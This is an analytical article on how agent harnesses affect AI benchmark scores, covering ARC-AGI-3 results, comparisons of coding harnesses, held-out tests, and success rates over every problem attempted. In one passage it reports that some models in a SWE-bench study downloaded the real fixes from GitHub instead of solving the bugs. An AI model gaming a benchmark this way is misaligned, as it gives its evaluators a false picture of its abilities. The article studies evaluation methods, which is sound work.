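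At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. It therefore did not reach its score by trying everything until something worked.

### Is the adapter general?

There is a good case that the adapter is fitted to the model rather than to the games. It contains no rules, strategies or hints for the games, so in Chollet's terms it gives the model no priors about them. Almost any long task would benefit from its two features, keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old material. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and trains its models to work with them. The Standard harness arguably puts the model at an unusual disadvantage because it doesn't keep the model's earlier reasoning, while a human player can remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

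OpenAI had already made this argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores excluded provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both conditions and label each result.

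One objection to the adapter is that it works only with one provider's models, so a developer who switches to another company's model can't keep using it. Another is that nobody outside the provider can inspect the reasoning it carries forward. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down. On this view, knowing what to write down is part of the ability the benchmark measures.

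Whether the adapter's score should count depends largely on whether memory is part of that ability. Astra solved nearly all of the games with the adapter, which contained nothing about them, so it could clearly learn them. Its lower Standard score shows that it was much worse at learning them from its own notes. The adapter result is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether Astra can handle an unfamiliar task through OpenAI's own interface, while the Standard result is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

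Equal conditions can still suit some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to have their earlier reasoning available, so removing it may hurt them more than models trained differently. The Standard harness has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a revised default prompt with an explicit invitation to carry information forward. Official scores from before and after that change therefore come from slightly different tests.

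### Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in a sentence that did not name the harness. News reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and the harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made it.

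| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% on semi-private games; 13.3% on public games | 38.3% on public games, in OpenAI's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on semi-private games | 99.9% on semi-private games |

With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model added 54.9 points. Moving Astra to the adapter added another 37.2, bringing its score to 99.9%. The split might be different if Sol had moved to the adapter first, but the table has no semi-private score for Sol with the adapter. OpenAI's test on the public games suggests that Sol would still have been far behind Astra. TNW's headline goes too far, because the new model contributed more than the new harness did.

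The mixed comparison is still easy to make, because ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without naming the harness beside either score.

Newer models score higher on both tests. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%.

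| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Probably 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Claude is only probable because it comes from ARC Prize's unlabelled table. If it is right, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead with an adapter but Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead without one, so the order of the models depends on the harness. The adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models, while the Standard scores are more than 30 points apart.

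Google's result weakens the objection that the adapter is specific to OpenAI. The idea of preserving a model's reasoning evidently carries over between providers, although each provider needs its own version of the code.

### The dispute over Agentica

The opposite problem is a harness that works with several models but may suit only one task. People argued about this on the day ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, when the company Symbolica announced a score of 36% on the public games. Symbolica used Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness built with its own software, Agentica. The best official score on the semi-private games was then about 0.5%.

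The result did not qualify for the official leaderboard, which excluded harnesses at the time. In the Hacker News discussion *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv relayed the developers' statement that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Other users called the leaderboard's rule arbitrary, arguing that a model cannot use tools without some harness. Critics said the prompts contained very detailed instructions for playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.

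Both sides could be right, because they may have been talking about different parts. Agentica is a general-purpose toolkit. In an inventory, it would be listed as "same every time" and the ARC-AGI-3 prompts as "written for this problem". The 36% score came from using the two together.

Reading the prompts can show whether they contain advice about the task. The test used for AlphaEvolve's hints works here with a small change. Whatever a player must be told to make legal moves, such as the format of the grid and the names of the actions, belongs to the problem statement. Advice to test each action early, or to look for a piece that the player controls, would be a hint. If the prompts contain such hints, the set-up is specific to these games, whatever the rest of the code can do.

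But you can't tell how much the hints helped by reading the prompts. Measuring that requires removing the hints and running the harness again, as Gideoni and colleagues did for circle packing. Prompts without hints don't prove that a harness is general, either. Developers might try hundreds of variations on the public games and keep the one that scored best. That version might not mention any game, but its score would still overestimate how well it would do on others. Detecting this requires testing the harness on tasks that weren't used in the tuning.

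Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* shows why it also helps to read the code. The post describes the harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products every day. That may well be true of the underlying agent loop and its basic tools for files and commands, but the code printed in the post adds a good deal more. It writes the current board to a file, keeps a searchable log of the game, tells the model to save its next moves in a particular format, and reminds it if it doesn't. Much of this belongs to the problem statement, because the model has to see the board and make moves somehow. The log goes beyond the problem statement by supplying the memory that the Standard harness leaves out, although a log would be useful for many other tasks too.

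The post compares its 99.95% with an official score of 30.16% for the same model, Claude Opus 5. The two runs differed in more than the harness. The Strands run covered 25 games, the number in the public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the official run used high rather than maximum reasoning effort because the testing window was short.

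Comparing public and semi-private scores is risky even when the harness stays the same. One participant in the Agentica discussion quoted ARC Prize's launch paper as calling the public games materially easier than the private ones. The current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games.

There is clearer evidence that Schema, the harness Zeng and colleagues built, carries over between models. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. On the public games it scored about 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is not fitted to one company's models. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and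 kept the better result. All the scores come from ARC-AGI-3, so they are no evidence that Schema would help with a different kind of task. The Provider Adapter is almost the reverse, since it has nothing to do with games but depends on the provider.

### The same model in different coding harnesses

If harnesses generally had to fit their models, a model should perform better in its own company's harness than in a neutral one. Two studies from 2026 tested this on programming tasks.

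Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, then ran both models in a neutral harness called deepagents. Each combination attempted the same 80 tasks twice. The tasks came from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The sample deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two companies' systems had disagreed in an earlier round, so it was not random.

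Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code and the independent OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line. The tasks came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. Liu and Han cut off internet access after finding that 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen models' early attempts had downloaded the actual fix from GitHub. They also reran many model-harness combinations unchanged to see how much results vary by chance.

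Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that Anthropic made, so only its results compare a company's own harness with neutral ones. The table shows them for the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed. A positive difference favours the company's harness.

| Study | Model | Company's own harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% (deepagents) | −1.25 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) |
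| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% (deepagents) | +1.25 (95% interval −4.4 to +6.9) |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | +2.0 (90% interval +0.4 to +3.9) |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.4% (OpenCode) | +1.8 (90% interval +0.2 to +3.5) |

Arjmandi's intervals are too wide to rule out an advantage of several points either way. Liu and Han found a small advantage for Claude Code on these tasks, but not on a separate set of the 45 hardest ones, where Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

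No harness was clearly better than another on the 45 hard tasks when results were averaged over all seven models. Changing the harness altered the result on about 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. A gain of a few points from a new harness may therefore be luck, and ruling that out requires knowing how much the old harness's score varies between runs.

Averages can hide larger differences between harnesses in both studies. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, partly because the model's replies sometimes hit a length limit that OpenCode didn't handle. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. In Arjmandi's study, Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points below the neutral one on tasks from company code and 23.7 points above it on contest tasks. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the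 data and had only 19 contest tasks, so the result needs a fresh test. If it holds up, how well a harness suits a model depends partly on the task, and reusability across models can't be judged entirely separately from reusability across tasks.

Differences in cost were often larger than differences in success. Liu and Han found that, on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models but three to four times as much with another. The differences came from the length of the instructions sent at every step, the amount of the conversation the harness kept, and the number of steps the model took. Arjmandi estimates that each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral harness with Claude and about 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Claude estimate is uncertain because 58 runs had no usage records, and the true ratio could be anywhere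 from 0.7 to 2.3 depending on which harness those runs' costs belong to.

The signs that a harness is fitted to a model are usually in its tools and default settings, so someone who reads only the prompts would miss them. *kw-bench* (2026) examined company-made harnesses running another company's model on office tasks. Claude Code turned PDF pages into images, which works well for a model that reads images as Claude does. In one run it fed 6.78 million characters of tool output back to the model, compared with 291,000 for OpenCode. OpenAI's Codex had editing and search tools in a format that the other company's model could not call.

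Training can also fit a model to a harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Developers could therefore keep a harness's code completely general and still produce a model and harness that work only together.

Changing the harness moved Astra's score by 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 but usually made little difference in programming. This is probably because the coding harnesses all let the model see most of its earlier work, while the Standard harness restricts this. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found a large effect on programming tasks when memory was scarce. Lewis allowed the model only 20,480 tokens of text at a time and compared a harness that kept the full conversation with one that shortened old tool results and stepped in when work stalled. The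 model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first harness and 72 with the second. Lewis then ran the second harness on three other models without retuning it, and all three improved, so a harness that manages memory well does not have to come from the model's own provider.

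## Running an unchanged harness on tasks it was not built for

Lewis tested one harness on several models. A test across tasks keeps both the harness and the model fixed and changes only the problem. It shows whether the parts marked "same every time" in an inventory still help on a new problem.

### The test, step by step

1. Freeze the harness. Save its code, prompts and settings, and note the version of the model, before anyone looks at the test tasks. From then on, only the statement of each problem may change.
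2. Choose held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in building or tuning the harness. Include some that are close to the original tasks and some that are further away.
3. Run the model on every task with the harness and again without it, under the same limits on time, money and actions. "Without" usually means in a minimal harness.
4. Repeat both kinds of run several times, because scores vary by chance.
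5. Report the difference on each task as well as the average, including the tasks where the harness made no difference or did harm.

Step 3 is easy to skip when the score with the harness is high, but a strong model might have scored just as well without the harness. If so, the harness has not usefully carried over to the new tasks.

How far to go in step 2 depends on which kind of overfitting the tester suspects. The ARC Prize Foundation distinguishes two kinds. In task-specific overfitting, people who know particular games build an agent and test it on those games. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. In domain-specific overfitting, people prepare an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of similar games or by writing strategies for such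 games into the harness. That agent may do well on new ARC-AGI-3 games and still be no better at other kinds of task.

| Distance | Starting from 26 circles | Starting from an ARC-AGI-3 game | What it suggests if the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | 27 circles | A new level of the same game | The harness relied on stored answers |
| New task, same domain | 16 points | A game the builders had not seen | Task-specific overfitting |
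| New domain | A scheduling problem | Something other than a grid puzzle | Domain-specific overfitting |

The last column uses "suggests" because a gain can also disappear when the new task is too hard for the model in any harness.

### The Duke harness on two unseen games

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested harnesses on games moderately different from the ones they were built for. It hired researchers to build general harnesses, gave them three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) as targets, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. With this harness, the model solved all three target games in about as many actions as people need.

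Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 with no harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

These two results don't fully support the foundation's conclusion that the performance of such harnesses on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three target games, yet the harness helped enormously on TR87 and not at all on BP35. A harness can therefore carry over to one unseen game and not another, and we can't tell which will happen from its success on the target games.

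Two games cannot show how often the harness helps. The foundation offered them as an example of extreme differences, so they are not a random sample. It could have found one game where the harness helped and one where it did not, whether the harness helped on most unseen games or only a few.

The BP35 result is also hard to interpret on its own. Opus 4.6 would score zero with and without the harness if the harness were useless on that game, but also if the game were too hard for the model with any harness. Later evidence points towards difficulty. When the same Duke team ran a newer harness with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, BP35 alone cost $298, about a fifth of the bill for all 25 public games. Lehmann and Vahdati, whose study is described below, let models revise their harnesses after playing both games. The revisions raised the average score by 8.11 points on TR87 but by only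 3.43 on BP35. The game can be beaten, though, since several harnesses built with human guidance have now scored 100% on every public game with newer models.

Testers should therefore report a double zero but not count it as evidence against the harness, unless they know that the model can solve the task another way. The same goes for tasks that the model already solves perfectly without the harness, because the harness cannot improve the score.

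### From two games to 25, and then to NetHack

The Duke team tested its newer harness more thoroughly. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose main part is a log of every move and the resulting board, which the model searches with code when it needs to check something. The team compared this harness with the same coding agent without the log, so the log was the only difference.

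On the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, the log raised each of three models' average scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points. With Opus 4.6, the model from the original test, the harness scored 42.4%.

The gains varied by game. On m0r0, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. On games where the current board shows most of the rules, the model did well with or without the log. A log supplies memory, so it helps only if the model was missing memory. This is one way a harness could greatly improve results on TR87 and leave them unchanged on another game.

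The Duke researchers had worked on ARC-AGI-3 games since before the launch, so these 25 games were hardly a held-out test. Fox and colleagues also tried the log in NetHack, an old dungeon-exploration game that can take more than 10,000 actions and ends permanently when the character dies. Each model played five times in a row and kept its log throughout. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got as far would win. The log made only a modest difference in the first attempt. By the fifth, GPT-5.6's best score so far averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, an open model, the averages were 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

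The idea carried over to a quite different game. But the team chose NetHack and presumably expected memory to matter there, so this was not a test on an unforeseen task.

### The harness adaptation gap

Lehmann and Vahdati ran a larger and stricter test in which models replaced the human builders. They had nine combinations of model and reasoning setting each build three harnesses independently. The models worked through OpenCode, the coding harness mentioned earlier, which stayed the same throughout. For each build, the model wrote a harness for playing ARC-AGI-3 and used it to play five development games. It then received the harness's code, moves, scores and costs, and could revise any part of the harness. After another round of play, it could revise the harness again. No human edited the code or gave advice between rounds.

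This produced 27 lineages, each with an original harness and two revisions, for a total of 81 frozen versions. Every version played the five development games and 20 held-out games. The models never received the held-out results, so those results could not influence the revisions. TR87 and BP35 were development games in this study.

To measure how much of an improvement fails to carry over, Lehmann and Vahdati define the harness adaptation gap. Let *H*₀ be the original harness and *H*ₜ the version after *t* revisions. *J*dev is the average score on the development games and *J*test the average on the held-out games. Then

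*G*ₜ = [*J*dev(*H*ₜ) − *J*dev(*H*₀)] − [*J*test(*H*ₜ) − *J*test(*H*₀)].

The first bracket is the gain the builder can see, and the second is the gain on games the builder never used. If the whole improvement carries over to those games, the gap is zero. The table shows this gap for the second revision, averaged over the 27 lineages.

| Games | Original harness | After two revisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
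| 5 development games | 26.13 | 34.55 | 8.42 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.54 | 27.34 | 2.80 (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35) |
| Harness adaptation gap | | | 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 (95% interval 1.78 to 9.77) |

About a third of the visible improvement on the development games carried over to the other games. Both groups started with similar scores, so an easier set of development games does not explain the gap.

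The interval for the held-out gain includes zero, which means the revisions may have had no benefit on average, or a benefit of several points. The interval for the gap does not include zero, so we can be fairly confident that the development games overstated the gain. The size of the gap is much less certain, because there were only five development games and one of them improved by 18.83 points. Leaving that game out reduces the gap to 3.02 points.

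Individual harnesses also varied around these averages. Of the 27 lineages, nine gained more than five points on the held-out games, three lost more than five, and 15 changed by less. Three of the nine combinations used models that initially scored close to zero and had little room to move in either direction, much like Opus 4.6 on BP35. Excluding those three combinations, the held-out gain was 4.82 points and the gap was 8.52.

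Two of the lineages, both with GPT-5.6 Sol, include a good and a bad revision. In one, according to the record, three development games had stopped because the harness allowed only 100 decisions. The model raised the limit to 120, improved how the harness described moving objects and made it remember completed levels. The held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at almost the same cost. In the other, the model replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. Over two revisions, the cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 per game and the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Several things changed at once in both cases, so we can't tell which change mattered. But a low decision limit would hold back any long game, so it's not surprising that the score in the first case rose on games the model had not used.

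### How much scores vary between runs

Lehmann and Vahdati also ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games. The runs' average scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a standard deviation of 3.99 points. Pairs of runs differed by 4.73 points on average. Scores on individual games varied far more, with a typical standard deviation of about 19 points.

These figures help to decide how many runs step 4 needs. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points and the runs are independent, the difference between one run with the new harness and one with the old has a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points. With three runs of each, the 95% interval around the average difference extends about 14 points either way. With eight runs of each, it extends a little under 5. A five-point gain from a single pair of runs is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, but this variation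 is too small to explain a jump from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game.

Lehmann and Vahdati picked three lineages and ran the original and final versions three more times each. The repeat runs confirmed the large changes but not the small one.

| Lineage | Change in the first test | Average change in three new pairs of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | +33.18 | +30.82 | 9.97 to 51.67 |
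| Large loss | −15.18 | −16.57 | −28.16 to −4.99 |
| Little change | −2.28 | −1.15 | −9.64 to 7.33 |

### Choosing which version to keep

The models could have kept an earlier version whenever a revision looked doubtful, but they never did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tried using the finished results to pick, for each lineage, whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games.

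The rule kept the original harness in nine lineages, the first revision in six and the second in 12. It raised the average held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points (95% interval 0.81 to 8.68), and five lineages ended up worse than they began, down from 12. The chosen versions cost $9.15 per game to run, compared with $7.57. Development scores may be useful for picking the better version even if they exaggerate its gain.

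Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule after seeing the held-out scores, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it. Its 1.72-point advantage over always using the latest version is also less certain than its advantage over the original.

Picking the best of the three versions by held-out score would have given an apparent gain of 6.13 points, but some of that gain would have been luck, and the games would no longer have been held out.

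### Harnesses designed to carry over

Three programming projects from 2026 tried to build harnesses that would work beyond the tasks used to improve them. In each, software proposed changes to a harness, tried them or checked them against records of earlier runs, and kept some. The researchers then froze the harness and tested it on other tasks.

In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs described earlier, and held out the other 450. The starting harness had only a command line and a short prompt. With GPT-5.4, the final harness raised the success rate from 54.0% to 66.0% on the 50 tasks and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the 450. An earlier method, AHE, started from the same harness and reached 63.0% on the 50 tasks and 54.7% on the 450.

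The main safeguard is a rule that a change to the harness may not mention a particular task, test or private function, or contain logic triggered by words that occur only in certain tasks. The rule also requires the change to state a principle and when it applies, so that the model can decide whether the principle is relevant to a bug in unfamiliar software.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. With the rule alone, the harness scored 62.0% on the 50 tasks and 58.4% on the held-out tasks. They then asked the model what it had found difficult about the harness and used its answers to suggest changes. The score on the 50 tasks rose to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. The final part, which merges separate lines of changes and discards doubtful ones, raised the held-out score to 60.4% and left the score on the 50 tasks at 66.0%. The last two harnesses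 therefore had the same score on the 50 tasks but differed by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks, a difference that only a held-out test could reveal.

The other 450 tasks were similar to the 50, because the 50 were a random sample and all the tasks came from the same small group of Python projects. Zhang and colleagues also ran the frozen harness with another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it raised the score on the 450 tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%. That is less than half the gain with GPT-5.4, either because the harness was partly fitted to its original model or because the stronger model needed it less.

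Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further from the original tasks in *TransHarness*. They ran each model three times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software problems, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Their method used these comparisons to write a few rules, each with a trigger and some advice. For example, a rule might prompt the model, once its own tests pass, to check whether they cover everything the task requires. They then tested the rules, unchanged, on two other benchmarks: DeepSWE, which shares no software projects with the 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, where about a third of the tasks involve scientific computing or machine learning.

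They tested three models, each in a lightweight harness and in its developer's own harness. The rules improved the score in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, but the individual gains are less certain. For the two configurations with the highest final scores, the gains were 3.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to 8.8) and 5.6 points (−1.1 to 12.4), and both intervals include zero. The method also produced a separate set of rules for each combination of model and harness, so the results show that rules carry over between tasks, but not whether they carry over between models.

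When Xia and colleagues ran an earlier method, Meta-Harness, on the same 100 tasks, it gained 2.0 points there and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. They explain the difference by counting separately the attempts that a change rescues and the ones it spoils. If *p* is the success rate before the change, *r* the share of failures that it rescues and *q* the share of successes that it spoils, then

gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*.

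The table gives both parts as percentages of all attempts on DeepSWE, where the original harness succeeded 73.2% of the time. The net figures may differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Method | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

All three methods rescued about the same number of failures, but TransHarness did best because it spoiled fewer successes. Avoiding spoiled successes matters more as models improve. At a success rate of 73.2%, there are almost three successes for every failure, so a change does net harm if *q* is more than about 37% of *r*. Some of the rescues and losses must be chance, since Liu and Han saw about 13% of results change on hard tasks when they reran the same harness. But chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers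 of each, so the net change is the better measure.

A change to a harness can make a model fail a task it would otherwise solve. For example, one rule first told the model to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model found that some failures were unrelated to the task, and limited the rule to failures caused by the current code change. A separately built harness without such reviews scored 67.3% on DeepSWE, compared with 73.2% for the original harness.

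*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved a harness on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of self-contained programming exercises, using a Qwen model. An earlier method, HGM, bases each change on one failed attempt. The new method also compares a harness's attempts at different tasks, or two harnesses' attempts at the same task. The idea is that a weakness that shows up repeatedly is more likely to come from the harness than from one exercise.

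Both harnesses were run unchanged on parts of SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, where the model has to find its way around large software projects.

| Harness | Polyglot, used for improvement | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| HGM | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

HGM's gain of 27.1 points on Polyglot almost disappeared on the other two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used small sets of tasks and few independent runs of the whole process, so another run might produce a different harness and a different result.

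Both methods did better when only the model changed. Liu and colleagues took harnesses improved on SWE-bench Verified with the Qwen model and ran them with two DeepSeek models. The Mendel Gödel Machine harness raised one model's score from 50.0% to 66.7% and the other's from 45.0% to 75.0%, while the HGM harness raised them to 60.0% and 70.0%. This test shows that the harnesses were not tied to Qwen, but it doesn't measure how they perform on new tasks, because it used the same 60 tasks that had guided the improvement.

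### Why the findings differ

The harness adaptation gap shows most of these results side by side. In the last two rows, the held-out gain is the average over two benchmarks.

| Harness | Tasks used for improvement | Gain on those tasks | Held-out tasks | Gain on held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and Vahdati, second revision | 5 games | 8.4 | 20 other games | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| AHE | 50 software bugs | 9.0 | 450 from the same collection | 3.1 | 5.9 |
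| HarnessCompass | 50 software bugs | 12.0 | 450 from the same collection | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 100 software tasks | 2.0 | A different benchmark | −4.1 | 6.1 |
| HGM | 60 exercises | 27.1 | Two different benchmarks | −0.9 | 28.0 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 exercises | 42.4 | Two different benchmarks | 11.7 | 30.7 |

The size of the gap does not by itself show how good a harness is, since Mendel Gödel Machine has both the largest gap and the largest held-out gain in the table. The gap measures how far the development score alone would mislead a reader, so testers should report it next to the held-out gain. Gaps can be compared only roughly across rows, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and the games use a different kind of score.

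The results in the table disagree less than the papers' headlines suggest. AHE, Meta-Harness and HGM, which the newer projects used as comparisons, mostly followed the same pattern as the harnesses in Lehmann and Vahdati's study, with clear gains during development and small gains or losses afterwards. The exceptions are the methods designed to carry over to new tasks.

HarnessCompass and TransHarness probably owe some of their advantage to the kinds of change they allow. HarnessCompass bans references to particular tasks, and TransHarness gives the model something to check and lets it work out the correction from the task at hand. When Xia and colleagues replaced these checks with fixed corrections, the score on DeepSWE fell from 76.4% to 65.5%. The models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study had no such restrictions.

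They also had far fewer tasks to learn from. When Xia and colleagues repeated their method with smaller sets of tasks, rules based on 25 and 50 tasks lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively. Rules based on 75 tasks raised it by 1.2 points, and rules based on all 100 raised it by 3.2. Five games may be too few to tell a general weakness from a peculiarity of one game, even though each game has several levels and produces a long record.

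The studies also differ in which revisions they count. Lehmann and Vahdati included every second revision, whether or not it looked like an improvement, because they wanted to know how reliable the revisions were. The programming projects kept only changes that passed some check, or picked the best of many candidates. Lehmann and Vahdati's own selection rule added 1.72 points, so selection explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because HGM also selects among many candidates and its gains still did not carry over.

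Another reason is that two programming benchmarks may have more in common than two ARC-AGI-3 games. Nearly every software task involves finding the right files, editing them and running tests, so advice about testing is useful in almost all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to remove this kind of overlap from ARC-AGI-3. It says it treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A "new task in the same domain" is therefore a harder test for a game-playing harness than for a coding one.

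The people who invented each successful method also ran the comparison and set up the rival methods, and they may have understood their own method better than the others. Holding out tasks doesn't remove that advantage, but a repeat of the comparison by someone with no stake in the result would.

All three projects stayed within programming and command-line work. Their tests can detect task-specific overfitting, where a harness is fitted to one collection of software tasks, but they can hardly detect domain-specific overfitting. A harness full of good advice on fixing software could pass all the tests and be no help with other kinds of work.

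## Counting successes over every problem attempted

The programming studies above reported results for every task, including the ones the harness failed. Announcements of mathematical discoveries often report only the successes, so readers can't tell how many other problems people tried. A harness's portfolio is the full list of problems people tried it on, including the failures. Readers need the whole portfolio to calculate a success rate.

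### From one success to a rate

A success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, helps to predict the next attempt only if the attempts had something important in common. Suppose engineers solve four of ten problems. If they built a new harness for each problem, the 40% rate reflects their own skill at building harnesses, and they would have to build an eleventh for the next problem. If they used the same harness for all ten, the rate measures how well that harness works, and another user can run it again.

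A single success is weak evidence about a rate, even if nobody left out any failures. One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, let *p* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96. The 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 21% to 100% after one success in one attempt, and from 17% to 69% after four in ten. When only a single success is reported, readers usually don't know how many problems were attempted, so they can't calculate an interval at all.

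### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues write that they wanted to share the results on every problem they tried with AlphaEvolve, even those they attempted only briefly. Reporting every attempt makes it possible to calculate a success rate. Quanta Magazine's figure of 23 improvements gives a rate of 23/67, or 34%, with a Wilson interval from 24% to 46%. If a stricter count found only 20 improvements, the rate would be 30%, with an interval from 20% to 42%.

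Many outcomes do not fit neatly under "improved", "matched" or "fell short", so it is unclear how strict to be. The paper lists its problems in no particular order, and the table classifies the first 30.

| Outcome | Problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Improved on the best published result | 8 | Difference bases, four autocorrelation problems |
| Beat an earlier construction or expectation, but not clearly a record | 4 | Overlapping thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible |
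| Matched the known or conjectured best | 8 | Stacking blocks over the edge of a table |
| Looked for a counterexample to a conjecture and found none | 3 | Sidorenko's conjecture about networks |
| Fell short | 5 | The Hardy–Littlewood inequality, the prime number theorem |
| Not tested separately | 2 | Sphere packing, which the team approached through a related problem |

The eight clear improvements would scale to about 18 across 67 problems. If the four unclear cases also counted as improvements, the estimate would be about 27, so a total of 23 is plausible.

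In one unclear case, the thin triangles, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction for particular numbers of triangles, but that construction served mainly to show what happens as the number grows without limit. In another, the team thought it knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied an inequality about polynomials. AlphaEvolve's examples suggested a different boundary, which revealed an oversight in the team's reasoning. The discovery was useful, but there was no published record to beat.

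The denominator matters just as much. Six of the first 30 problems already had a proven answer, so no improvement was possible. For seven others, the existing result is conjectured to be the best possible, and if it is, no harness can improve on it.

| Problems in the denominator | Clear improvements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 30 | 8 | 27% |
| The 28 that the team tested separately | 8 | 29% |
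| The 22 of those without a proven answer | 8 | 36% |
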